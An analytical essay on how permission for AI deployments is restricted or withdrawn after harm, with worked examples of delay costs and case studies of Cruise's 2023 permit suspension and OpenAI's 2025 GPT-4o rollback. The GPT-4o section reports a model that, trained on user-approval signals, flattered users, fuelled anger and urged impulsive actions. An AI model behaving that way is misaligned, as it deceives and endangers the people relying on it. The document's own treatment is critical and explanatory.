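# Withdrawing permission for large AI deployments after evidence of harm

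## The steps from evidence of harm to a changed deployment

A deployment is an AI system in use by customers, the public or staff. Every deployment depends on some kind of permission, which may be a licence, a contract, a regulator's approval or the operator's own choice to leave the system on. When evidence shows that a deployment is doing harm, someone has to be able to restrict it, suspend it or stop paying for it. This can happen quickly. Stan (2026) reported in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a US government order had forced Anthropic to disable its Claude Fable 5 model three days after launch. Often, though, nobody intervenes, because the people who see the harm cannot act on it or the people who could act wait for better evidence. Stopping a deployment too readily also does damage, since many people may rely on a system that turns out to have been fine.

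A correction path is the sequence from evidence of harm to a changed deployment and a rule for its return. It has seven steps. Someone detects the harm and reports it to a person who can act. A trigger (a finding, an event or a threshold) prompts a decision. Someone carries out the decision, and someone checks that the system is off or changed. The last step is a return condition, which sets out what the operator must show before the system resumes.

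### The chain, link by link

Suppose a city benefits office uses an AI system to decide claims, and the system wrongly refuses 200 people a day. Each wrong refusal looks like any other refusal, so the harm shows only in the total, and somebody has to be counting to detect it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an incident-response framework from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists sources a developer could count from: repeated tests of the live model, automatic screening of inputs and outputs, user complaints, outside researchers, and the press. More monitoring is not always better, because staff who receive a stream of false alarms come to treat every alarm as false. Slow social effects of wide adoption may also never register as an incident.

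Whoever notices the harm then has to reach someone with the power to act, and organisations can unintentionally prevent this. An essay on AI risk management from the Knight First Amendment Institute draws on the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, who argued that routines built for efficiency tend to screen out the information about risk that regulators want firms to find. *The Difference Between an AI Control and a Description of One* (Loring and Baptista, 2026), written by lawyers who advise companies on AI governance, describes an escalation path that stalls because it ends with a person who cannot suspend the system. In the benefits office, the complaints clerk tells a team leader, the team leader tells the vendor's account manager, and the complaint goes no further.

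Triggers commonly fail because they apply only after harm has occurred. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) stress-tested the reporting rules in the EU AI Act and in SB 53, California's law on the most capable AI models, and found that both mostly have this flaw. Under SB 53, if a model's weights leave the developer's systems without permission, that counts as a critical safety incident only once it has led to death, injury or property damage. A developer can also see its model help someone work towards a weapon and never learn whether harm followed. These rules cover only reporting, which should be easier to trigger than stopping a deployment. The paper proposes allowing escalation before harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the risk and its result.

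Thresholds set in advance also miss what their writers did not foresee. The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of chatbot filters that were designed to block forbidden outputs but did little for users whose very long conversations wore down the model's safety training. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want a manual route alongside the automatic one. Another remedy is to make permission provisional. Under the scheme proposed in *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a regulator could revoke a certificate after an incident. It could also do so before anyone was hurt, if the evidence behind the certificate proved inaccurate or the system had changed beyond its approved scope.

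People can fail to act even when a clear trigger makes a response mandatory. In *The Law of Stop*, a law professor's study of how legal systems halt dangerous machinery and software, Perez (2026) cites airline pilots on unstable approaches, who are required to abandon the landing but do so only about 3% of the time. An AI company deciding whether to withdraw its own product faces heavier pressures than a pilot does. O'Brien and colleagues name lost revenue, customers who move to a rival, and the suspicion that the rival will be less careful. They advise companies to automate the response where people would be too slow, write down who decides when senior staff are out of reach, and consider sharing that power widely, as Toyota did with the cord that lets any worker pause the production line.

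A decision to withdraw a system can be hard to carry out. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on running models, looked for documented procedures to slow access, suspend a customer, retire a model version and, in a catastrophe, terminate the platform. Four vendors offered these, and only partially. Stopping a system is harder when it acts through other software. Perez explains that instructions a model has already issued may still take effect after the model stops, and that a program that loses one tool may retry through another. For example, the benefits office could switch its system off at noon and still mail that morning's refusals at five.

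Someone has to check that a system has stopped and will stay stopped. In July 2013 firefighters dealing with a fire on a parked oil train in Quebec shut down its locomotive, as railway instructions directed. With no engine running, the air brakes lost pressure, and the train rolled down into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where 47 people died. With software, the problem is more often that outsiders cannot see whether an order has been carried out. Perez points to US orders that required the photo-app company Everalbum in 2021 and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2024 to delete face-recognition models. Both orders rely on the firm's own sworn statement that it complied, and a firm can copy a model very quickly. Loring and Baptista distinguish between a written control, the mechanism that carries it out, and the record that it worked. For the benefits office, these are a memo ordering the suspension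 (the one a manager usually sees), a changed setting on the server, and a log with no new decisions in it.

Aviation has well-developed conditions for returning aircraft to service. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two fatal crashes, and lifted the order in November 2020, once it had specified the corrective work each aircraft needed before flying again. Return depended on proof that the risk had gone, not on a set date or the end of the accident investigation. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) drafts an equivalent for an AI model that has caused losses while exceeding its safeguards: halt the model, audit everything it did in that period, repair the harm, and resume only after the safeguards have been validated against the capability the model actually showed. Existing AI rules contain little like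 this. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company frameworks and found binding stop requirements in seven, but none of those fully specified when operation may resume. Without such conditions, a suspension can become permanent through neglect, or end quietly once people have stopped paying attention.

### Authority, control and enforcement

Three things must be in place before a decision can change a deployment. Legal authority is the right, under a law, permit or contract, to order that the deployment change or stop. Operational control is the practical ability to change or stop it. Enforcement is the means of making an unwilling recipient comply with the order. The benefits office can lack any one of these.

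Suppose the city's auditor has found the 200 daily refusals. The vendor hosts the system, and its engineer could switch it off in a minute. But neither the contract nor any statute gives anyone at the city the right to order that, so the system keeps running.

The city then renegotiates and gains the right to suspend the deployment with a day's notice. By this time, forty district offices have installed their own copies, and the central office has no list of them and no access to them. Its suspension order is valid, but most of the copies keep running.

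Finally, the city moves the whole system back to the vendor's server, where a single command could shut it down. The city orders the shutdown, but the vendor, which earns a fee on each decision the system makes, refuses. The contract sets no penalty for refusing, the city cannot withhold payment, and a court hearing is months away.

There is some evidence on which of these gaps is common. Perez had two language models from rival companies classify 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, and settled their disagreements by rules fixed beforehand. AI was central to the harm in 1,213 incidents, and in 972 of those, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. A way to stop it was available but unused in 340 of the 972, and possible but absent in the other 632. Of those 632, 506 lacked legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked the technology.

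The 80% figure should be read with caution, because a catalogue of things that went wrong will contain few quiet successes and the coding rules generally exclude a withdrawal that comes after the harm is complete. A shopping mall that docked its security robots within days of one hitting a child counts as "no stop", though most people would call that a correction. The split between law and technology is even less certain. The two models' answers on whether a stop was feasible matched only about 60% of the time, and a coding convention placed deepfakes and similar content on the legal side. The pattern also reverses for machines that act in the world. Among systems acting with little supervision, the technology for a stop was what was missing in 30 of 35 cases. With software like the benefits system, the more likely problem is that nobody has the right to order a stop, whereas a delivery robot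 may have no adequate means of stopping.

### From limits to shutdown

Stopping a deployment is rarely all or nothing. O'Brien and colleagues set out a range of corrections in September 2023, when very little had been published on what to do about a model after release. The table follows their range, though they treat rollback mainly as a fallback for customers and place suspension and recall under shutdown.

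| Correction | What the operator does | Who still has the system |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocks certain people or groups, or admits only an approved list | Everyone not excluded |
| Limits on volume | Caps prompts, calls or end users | Most users, with less capacity |
| Limits on features | Filters outputs, or removes the ability to act without supervision | Everyone, with less capability |
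| Limits on uses | Bars high-stakes applications or cuts links to outside tools | Users in permitted fields |
| Rollback | Restores an earlier version | Everyone, on the older version |
| Suspension | Turns the system off pending a fix or review | Nobody, or a few safety-critical customers |
| Recall | Takes a version off the market | Nobody, unless a repair restores it |
| Shutdown | Cuts the power or destroys the model | Nobody |

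A measure's name is a poor guide to its severity. In December 2023, the US road-safety regulator announced a recall of about two million Teslas, but the remedy was a software update that added driver alerts and restrictions, and every car stayed on the road.

The whole range depends on the developer, or someone else upstream, controlling access to the model. Some developers instead publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has that file can run the model on their own hardware. The developer can delete the original download page but not the copies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that wholesale rollback is impossible and that the developer cannot ensure that users install a corrected version. Detection is also harder because, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), there is no central point from which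 to monitor how people use the model, and the hidden marks that might trace a copy to its source are harder to maintain once the weights are public.

A regulator with the right powers can still order a particular hospital or bank to stop using a downloaded model. O'Brien and colleagues note that large deployments mostly run on rented data-centre hardware, whose owners could also cut them off. Both methods work on one deployment at a time.

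### What delay costs

If a system does harm at a steady rate, the harm done before correction equals the daily rate multiplied by the total delay.

*Illustration 1 (invented numbers).* The benefits system makes 200 wrongful decisions a day. The office takes 10 days to detect the problem, 20 to decide what to do and 1 to switch the system off.

200 × (10 + 20 + 1) = 6,200 wrongful decisions

Halving the detection time saves 5 days, or 1,000 decisions. Halving the decision time saves 10 days, or 2,000 decisions, and halving the execution time saves half a day, or 100 decisions. Engineering effort goes into a faster off-switch, but here that saves only a twentieth as much as deciding faster. These proportions depend on how long each step takes. In an office where the harm stayed hidden for a year, faster detection would save the most. If the harm were growing instead of steady, each day saved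 at any step would prevent more harm, because the day removed is the last and worst.

### How sure is sure enough

Deciding quickly usually means deciding on weaker evidence. The decision can result in a false stop, which halts an acceptable deployment, or a missed stop, which leaves an unacceptable one running. Emergency stop buttons on escalators carry both risks. Washington's transit authority once left its buttons unadvertised for fear that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator and strangled a rider. In February 2026, at a station near Boston, people walked past a man trapped at the foot of an escalator for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked button. He died ten days later. Perez reports that the operator then ran a publicity campaign, and that when the same escalator trapped a second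 rider in July, someone pressed the button within about two minutes.

A simple rule weighs the error of stopping a deployment needlessly against the error of letting a harmful one continue. Let C be the loss from stopping, which occurs whether or not the evidence of harm is right. Let H be the harm that stopping would prevent if the evidence is right, and p the probability that it is right. Stopping is worthwhile when p × H exceeds C.

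*Illustration 2 (invented numbers).* With C at 10 million and H at 50 million, p must exceed 10 ÷ 50, or 0.2.

An operator following this rule would often halt a system when the evidence of harm is probably wrong. At p = 0.3, seven in ten stops would be false, but the policy would still produce an average gain of 5 million per stop. A high rate of false stops is therefore weak evidence that a regime is too strict.

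Suppose a milder correction, such as a limit on features, costs 1 million and would avert 20 million of the 50 million in harm. It is worth imposing once p passes 0.05, and a full stop becomes the better choice only when p is above 0.3. This supports restricting the deployment early and suspending it as the evidence gets stronger.

Leaving the decision to the operator is also a problem under this rule, because the operator typically bears most of C and only part of H. If the operator would suffer a tenth of the harm, its own H is 5 million, which is less than the 10 million cost of stopping, so even conclusive evidence would not make stopping worthwhile by its own calculation.

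In practice, all of these quantities have to be estimated, and C is easy to underestimate. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. Perez recounts that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, permitting fell sharply and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, so some of the cost outlasted the halt.

### Dependence and the closing window

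The cost of withdrawing a system, C, tends to rise with time. O'Brien and colleagues observe that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on either. Dependence grows as more people use a system and use it for more sensitive work. In the benefits office's first year with the system, the caseworkers who used to decide claims still work there. Five years later they have left, and suspending the system would leave nobody to decide claims. If C rises from 10 million to 30 million while the harm, H, stays at 50 million, the probability of harm needed to justify withdrawal rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Once C exceeds 50 million, withdrawal is not justified even if the harm is certain.

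Delay also reduces H, because a stop can't avert harm that has already happened. If half of the 50 million has occurred by the time anyone decides, a stop needs p above 0.4 instead of 0.2, even if it still costs 10 million. Waiting for stronger evidence can therefore raise the strength of evidence required.

Operators can keep C low by preparing for withdrawal in advance. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts that require customers in critical fields to keep a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Few customers will like paying for a fallback they hope not to need, especially if it means employing extra caseworkers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* goes further, saying that a deployment should never create dependencies that prevent safe rollback or shutdown, and that if it has, the operator must restore that ability before the system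 continues safety-relevant work.

In *The Correction Window*, Khodjaev (2026), an analyst and former bank executive in Uzbekistan, defines the correction window as the time between when people with authority to act can see that a system has gone wrong and when its consequences become irreversible. Khodjaev argues that each new dependence on AI narrows the window, because the skills and procedures that the system replaced waste away. The mechanism is plausible, but Khodjaev calls the window measurable without offering a measurement for AI, so the claim that it is closing faster than in any earlier field remains a judgement. The definition also leaves out the time before anyone can see the problem. In the benefits office, that would be ten days, and by then 2,000 people would already have received a wrongful refusal.

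## Cruise robotaxis in California, 2023: a permit is suspended

On 24 October 2023 California's regulator suspended the permits that allowed Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, to run cars with nobody at the wheel. The regulator had clear legal authority, and Cruise could stop its whole fleet at once. But the regulator had little information of its own about what the cars had done, and relied largely on Cruise for it.

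### Two permits and the power to suspend

A company that wanted to sell rides in driverless cars needed permission from two state agencies, which did not always act together. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided whether the cars could run on public roads without a driver, and issued a deployment permit for commercial use. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates for-hire transport, decided whether the company could carry passengers. On 10 August 2023, the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) let Cruise expand its driverless passenger service. San Francisco had asked the commission to impose safety requirements first, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

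Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, explains that the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit at the time. The DMV thought either step too drastic and persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

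The grounds for suspension were broad. According to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the department could suspend a deployment permit if it determined that the vehicles were not safe for the public, or if the manufacturer had misrepresented safety information. It could suspend a testing permit for any act or omission that made testing an unreasonable risk, and it had to act immediately if safety on the road required it. None of these grounds set a numerical threshold, such as crashes per million miles, so the department had to use its own judgement. It had acted against only one other company, Pony.ai, whose test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in 2021.

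### What Cruise told its regulators

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car began to pull over instead of staying put, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

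Staff at Cruise knew about the dragging within hours. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired after the suspension, collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise filed the firm's report with the CPUC (Cruise, 2024). At 3:45 a.m. an engineer posted in the company's incident channel that the car had moved with the pedestrian beneath it. Staff discussed the dragging at two meetings, at 6:00 and 6:45, which 109 people attended in total. But senior executives were preoccupied with early press reports that blamed their car for the accident and left out the Nissan. They planned to play regulators a 45-second video from the car's cameras without commentary and answer any questions.

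Cruise gave five briefings on 3 October.

| Time | Audience | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10:05 a.m. | Mayor's office | Connection problems probably obscured the video, and nobody mentioned the dragging |
| 10:30 a.m. | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator | The video never reached the dragging, and nobody mentioned it. Cruise sent the full file at 1:40 p.m. |
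| 11:30 a.m. | DMV and California Highway Patrol | Cruise and the DMV dispute which footage played. Nobody mentioned the dragging |
| About 12:30 p.m. | CPUC, by telephone | Cruise's talking points omitted the dragging. Its employee recalled offering the video, and the CPUC's analyst denied it |
| 3:30 p.m. | City transport, police and fire officials | The video played properly. Officials noticed the second movement and asked about it |

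The case came to centre on what Cruise showed the DMV at their meeting. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not disclose any later movement. Most of the Cruise employees who attended told Quinn Emanuel that the full video had played, though one shared the DMV's recollection. A forensic search of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played the full video, or tried to, and that it might have frozen at the critical moment.

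There is reason to be cautious about that conclusion, because the firm interviewed no regulators and, as the legal scholar Smith (2024) pointed out, its clients included Cruise and General Motors. But both sides accept that nobody from Cruise told the DMV that the car had dragged a person, and this matters more than the dispute about the video. Some employees recalled hearing afterwards that a colleague in the meeting was relieved the DMV had not noticed.

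Cruise's written reports also left out the dragging. A federal order required the company to describe events before, during and after a crash within one day. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the report, and the colleagues who checked it did not add it. The paralegal alone decided whether anything had changed for the ten-day update. The paralegal asked colleagues for news, misunderstood a reply about the pedestrian's medical condition, and reported no updates. By then, more than a hundred people at Cruise had opened the database holding the accident file.

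The DMV had no equivalent report to examine. Its rules required crash reports from companies testing vehicles but not from companies running a commercial service under a deployment permit, and the car was operating under a deployment permit that night.

### From the missing footage to a national halt

The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency. On 10 October it asked Cruise for complete footage. Three days later Cruise presented a nine-minute compilation that left out footage from the low front cameras, which gave the clearest view of the impact and the dragging. Officials insisted on the original nine-camera video, and Cruise uploaded it that day. At a meeting on 16 October, officials from the DMV and the Highway Patrol accused the company of misleading them. The same day, NHTSA opened an investigation into four incidents involving Cruise cars and pedestrians.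 Cruise had reported only two of them, and NHTSA had learned of the others from social media.

On the evening of 23 October, a political consultant with a contact in the governor's office warned Cruise that a suspension was coming. The next morning, the company's chief executive called the DMV's director to ask for another solution. According to Cruise, the director had already said he kept his distance from the investigation. The order arrived at 10:28 a.m. and took effect immediately.

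The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, but let it keep testing with a safety driver. Cruise had five days to request a hearing, and the department then had 21 days to hold one, but a request would not delay the suspension. Police could impound any car that ran in violation of the suspension. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reported that the CPUC quickly suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers as well.

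The suspension had no end date. To get its permits back, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies, and the DMV sent it eight requests for information. Five were for safety information, including a root-cause analysis of the accident and evidence that Cruise had tested its changes. The other three were about disclosure, including why Cruise had not supplied complete, unedited data at the start. This is a more detailed condition for reinstatement than most AI rules contain, but the DMV set no measurable standard for meeting it and kept the final decision for itself.

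Cruise voluntarily halted its driverless fleet everywhere on 26 October, including in Arizona and Texas, where California's order did not apply. It could do this easily because it had never sold a car to anyone outside Cruise and General Motors. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), submitted to NHTSA on 2 November, lists the DMV's decision and the need to rebuild trust among the company's reasons. It also cites a new estimate that the same fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

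That estimate is hard to check against experience because Cruise cars had driven only about 5 million miles in total. If such collisions occur at random, the chance of at least one in that distance is 1 − e^(−5/10), or about 39%, at the higher rate, and 1 − e^(−5/100), or about 5%, at the lower one. One accident is too little evidence to tell whether Cruise was unlucky or the fault was more common than it thought.

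In the filing, Cruise recalled 950 driverless systems. As with Tesla's recall a month later, the remedy was new software, here for the part of the system that detects collisions. Cruise said that a car with the update would have stayed still on 2 October. It had already updated its supervised test cars and promised to update the driverless fleet before returning it to service. The recall fixed the defect, but the suspension stayed in force because Cruise still had to satisfy the DMV.

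### The crash or the withheld evidence

The later penalties were all for failures in Cruise's reporting. In June 2024, the CPUC fined Cruise $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise paid $1.5 million over the incomplete federal reports. In November, it agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The three penalties total just over $2.1 million. SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident, But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024) put Cruise's settlement with the injured pedestrian at $8 million.

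The criminal case is also relevant to how much of the silence was deliberate. Quinn Emanuel had found no evidence that Cruise employees set out to mislead regulators. Ten months later, the company accepted responsibility for a charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The charge concerned the written report, so it does not settle what happened in the DMV meeting, and a company may accept responsibility to avoid a trial. Still, Cruise's decision is hard to reconcile with the law firm's account that employees meant well and were hampered by a poor internet connection.

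The DMV's suspension order listed the danger of Cruise's vehicles ahead of the company's misrepresentation, and either ground would have been enough under the regulations, so the order does not establish that Cruise was suspended mainly for withholding evidence. The two grounds are also hard to separate, because the movement Cruise failed to mention was the evidence of the defect. A regulator who saw only the first few seconds would have seen a robotaxi brake hard for a person whom another driver had thrown in front of it, which looks like bad luck. The remaining seconds showed that the car moved because it had failed to detect the person underneath it.

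Withholding the evidence still seems to have made the outcome much worse for Cruise. In August, when Cruise cars were obstructing fire crews, the DMV had settled for a smaller fleet. The fault in October was again one that software could correct, and Cruise had a remedy ready within a month. If Cruise had described the dragging on the first morning and offered to stop until it had fixed the software, the DMV might well have accepted. This is a guess, since the DMV never had to make that decision. The October injury was far more serious than anything in August, and the DMV, which could not order a partial restriction, might have suspended the permit anyway.

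Cruise's silence delayed the suspension, which came 22 days after the crash. The DMV did not have the full video for the first 11 days, then took another 11 to decide. Carrying out the decision took almost no time. Cruise's driverless cars kept operating with the faulty software throughout. NHTSA had received the complete video on the afternoon of 3 October, and city officials had watched it repeatedly, but the DMV, which had the power to suspend the permit, had to learn about the dragging in conversation.

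A regulator like the DMV cannot inspect every drive, so it has to trust most of what an operator reports. The misrepresentation ground supports that trust because an operator that misleads the regulator risks losing its whole permit. The rule only works if the regulator eventually finds out, and the DMV did because Cruise had shown the same accident to several agencies on the same day. An operator with a single regulator, and no police or firefighters at the scene, could have hidden the deception for longer.

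NHTSA tried to depend less on Cruise's goodwill. Its consent order required Cruise to report regularly, for at least two years, on miles driven, software changes and traffic violations. Cruise also had to report the safety benchmarks it used, including any that would require it to shrink its operations. Such a benchmark comes close to a formal trigger, although Cruise would choose it and measure its own performance against it.

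### General Motors stops paying

General Motors owned about 79% of Cruise, so it could reduce its support at any time without the contractual trigger that an outside investor in an AI company might negotiate. It had already used its influence in the days after the suspension, when it pressed Cruise to add the dragging to its next federal report. Quinn Emanuel described Cruise as largely independent of its parent, but as Smith noted, the firm's report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions, which leaves a gap in the evidence on why General Motors stopped funding Cruise.

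Cruise cut its workforce by 24% in December 2023. In January 2024, General Motors blamed poor leadership for the crisis and hoped that admitting this would help return the cars to the road (Welch, *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*, 2024). General Motors told investors the same month that it would cut spending on Cruise by about $1 billion that year. But Cruise resumed driving with human supervisors in May (Cruise, *Equipment Recall Report*, 2024), and General Motors put in another $850 million in June.

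In late 2024 General Motors announced it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. Cruise never regained permission to operate without a driver in California, and in February 2025 it confirmed that the passenger service would not return. General Motors kept the technology for the driver-assistance system in its cars.

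The suspension probably contributed to General Motors' decision to stop funding Cruise, but it is unlikely to have been the only cause. It shut Cruise's main commercial service and led to the national halt, so the company spent heavily for a year while earning almost nothing from fares. Its rival Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, kept its permits and continued to grow. But General Motors ended the funding more than a year after the suspension, and had invested again in between. Running robotaxis was also extremely expensive even with a valid permit. A more patient parent company, or one with a cheaper service to support, might have paid for Cruise to complete the DMV's requirements.

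The DMV's suspension was temporary, and Cruise could have had it lifted by meeting the DMV's conditions. After General Motors stopped funding Cruise, nobody was left to pursue reinstatement. The suspension became permanent without the DMV ever having to decide whether Cruise had met the conditions.

### New powers short of suspension

California has since given the DMV the intermediate powers it lacked in August 2023. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the new regulations, which the department proposed in April 2025 and adopted a year later. The department can now order a company to run fewer cars, avoid certain areas, drive more slowly, stay off the road in bad weather, limit its operating hours, or put a human in the vehicle. A company that wants a restriction lifted has to submit data showing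 how it has addressed the problem.

In a situation like that of August 2023, the DMV can therefore now impose a restriction that it previously had to negotiate. It can also act on weaker evidence, because halving a fleet disrupts service less than stopping one. But the department may use the milder measures to postpone a necessary suspension, particularly when thousands of people depend on the service. The regulations leave the choice to the department, so this risk depends largely on how willing it is to move from a restriction to a full suspension.

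Local emergency officials now have a narrower power to close an area to driverless vehicles during an incident. The operator must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. If cars do not stay out of the area, the DMV can restrict or suspend the permit. The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. They let people who can see the problem for themselves keep the cars off a few streets for, say, an hour.

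The new rules also close the reporting gap that the Cruise accident exposed. Companies must now send the DMV crash reports whichever permit they hold, even if the federal government drops its own reporting requirement. They must also report cars stranded in traffic, which the DMV previously learned of only from social media and the news. The DMV can now act against a company solely for failing to answer a preliminary request for information.

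These duties would not have been enough in October 2023, because Cruise already had to give NHTSA a written account of the crash and left out the dragging. Evidence from outside the company offers better protection. Police can now issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but they leave it in the car and rely on the manufacturer to forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer has marked it as urgent. The CPUC's separate requirements for robotaxis are unchanged, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), so a passenger service still answers to two state agencies.

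A company can correct a problem while keeping its permission to operate, as Waymo did after a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. The power cut disabled traffic signals and left Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo kept its permits and updated its software to handle blackouts better. By then it was carrying more than a million passengers a month in California, so suspending its permits would have been far more disruptive than suspending Cruise's.

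That same month, Waymo filed a recall with NHTSA because its cars could drive past school buses that had stopped for children. The recall covered about 3,000 vehicles. Waymo had already updated their software before filing, and the service continued. The school district in Austin, Texas, which had recorded many of the original violations, reported more after the update.

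## GPT-4o, 2025: OpenAI withdraws an update without a formal trigger

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users excessively. No regulator ordered the withdrawal, and the update had not crossed any written threshold. OpenAI could act alone because it had the right to change the model, controlled the servers, and still had the previous version. In August it removed GPT-4o itself from ChatGPT, but restored it after users protested and kept it for another six months.

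### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of OpenAI's two post-mortems, explains that the April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) in check. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

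Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experienced staff chat with the model, and let a small number of users try it. Its safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. The automated results were good and the trial users liked the new version, but some staff testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and a week later called this the wrong decision.

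It is unclear how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Four employees also told the newspaper that trial users were more likely to return daily to the new version. If this account is right, OpenAI's staff had detected the problem before launch and the company gave more weight to the usage figures.

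OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, already had a section on avoiding sycophancy, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025). But no launch test checked whether the model complied. Such a test was feasible, since OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

### Five days in April

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all of ChatGPT on Friday. The table follows the correction path from there.

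| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| Detection | Users posted examples of absurd praise, and OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend |
| Report | The complaints were public, and the company was already watching for them |
| Trigger | None fixed in advance. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI judged that the model was not behaving as expected |
| Decision | On Sunday the company chose to go back to a version from late March |
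| Execution | Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours |
| Check | OpenAI confirmed on 2 May that ChatGPT was using the earlier version of GPT-4o |
| Return condition | None for this update, though OpenAI promised new tests for later ones |

OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm while engineers prepared the slower rollback. They spread the rollback over a day to keep the service stable. The prompt change let OpenAI act on the first clear evidence without waiting for the full rollback.

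Several things made this correction unusually easy. Users could spot the fault from a single reply. When one mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Withdrawing the update also put little existing revenue at risk. Nobody lost access to ChatGPT, subscribers had no obvious reason to stop paying, and few people could have come to depend on an update that was only days old, though OpenAI did give up the increase in daily use that its trial had found. The episode is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI would act as quickly on a hidden fault, or on one that was expensive to fix.

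The number of people affected is uncertain. OpenAI's shorter post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, which is a rough ceiling on how many could have used the update in the few days it was live. OpenAI did not publish how many people received sycophantic answers or acted on them.

### The fault that remained

The rollback removed the most conspicuous flattery, but the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. The company described it as more balanced, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and this version was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

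OpenAI had seen earlier signs of a more serious problem. In March, Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no human had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, but OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases are not limited to the few days of the April update, and they cannot show how often the chatbot caused a crisis or made one worse. But they suggest that OpenAI left a harmful deployment running for months after it had fixed the version people were mocking.

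After August 2025, OpenAI did analyse a sample of conversations. It estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 people if ChatGPT had 800 million users. Some of them would have been ill anyway, so this is not a count of people ChatGPT harmed. But it shows that a problem can affect more than half a million people and still be almost invisible in a small sample of chats.

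### A rule for launches

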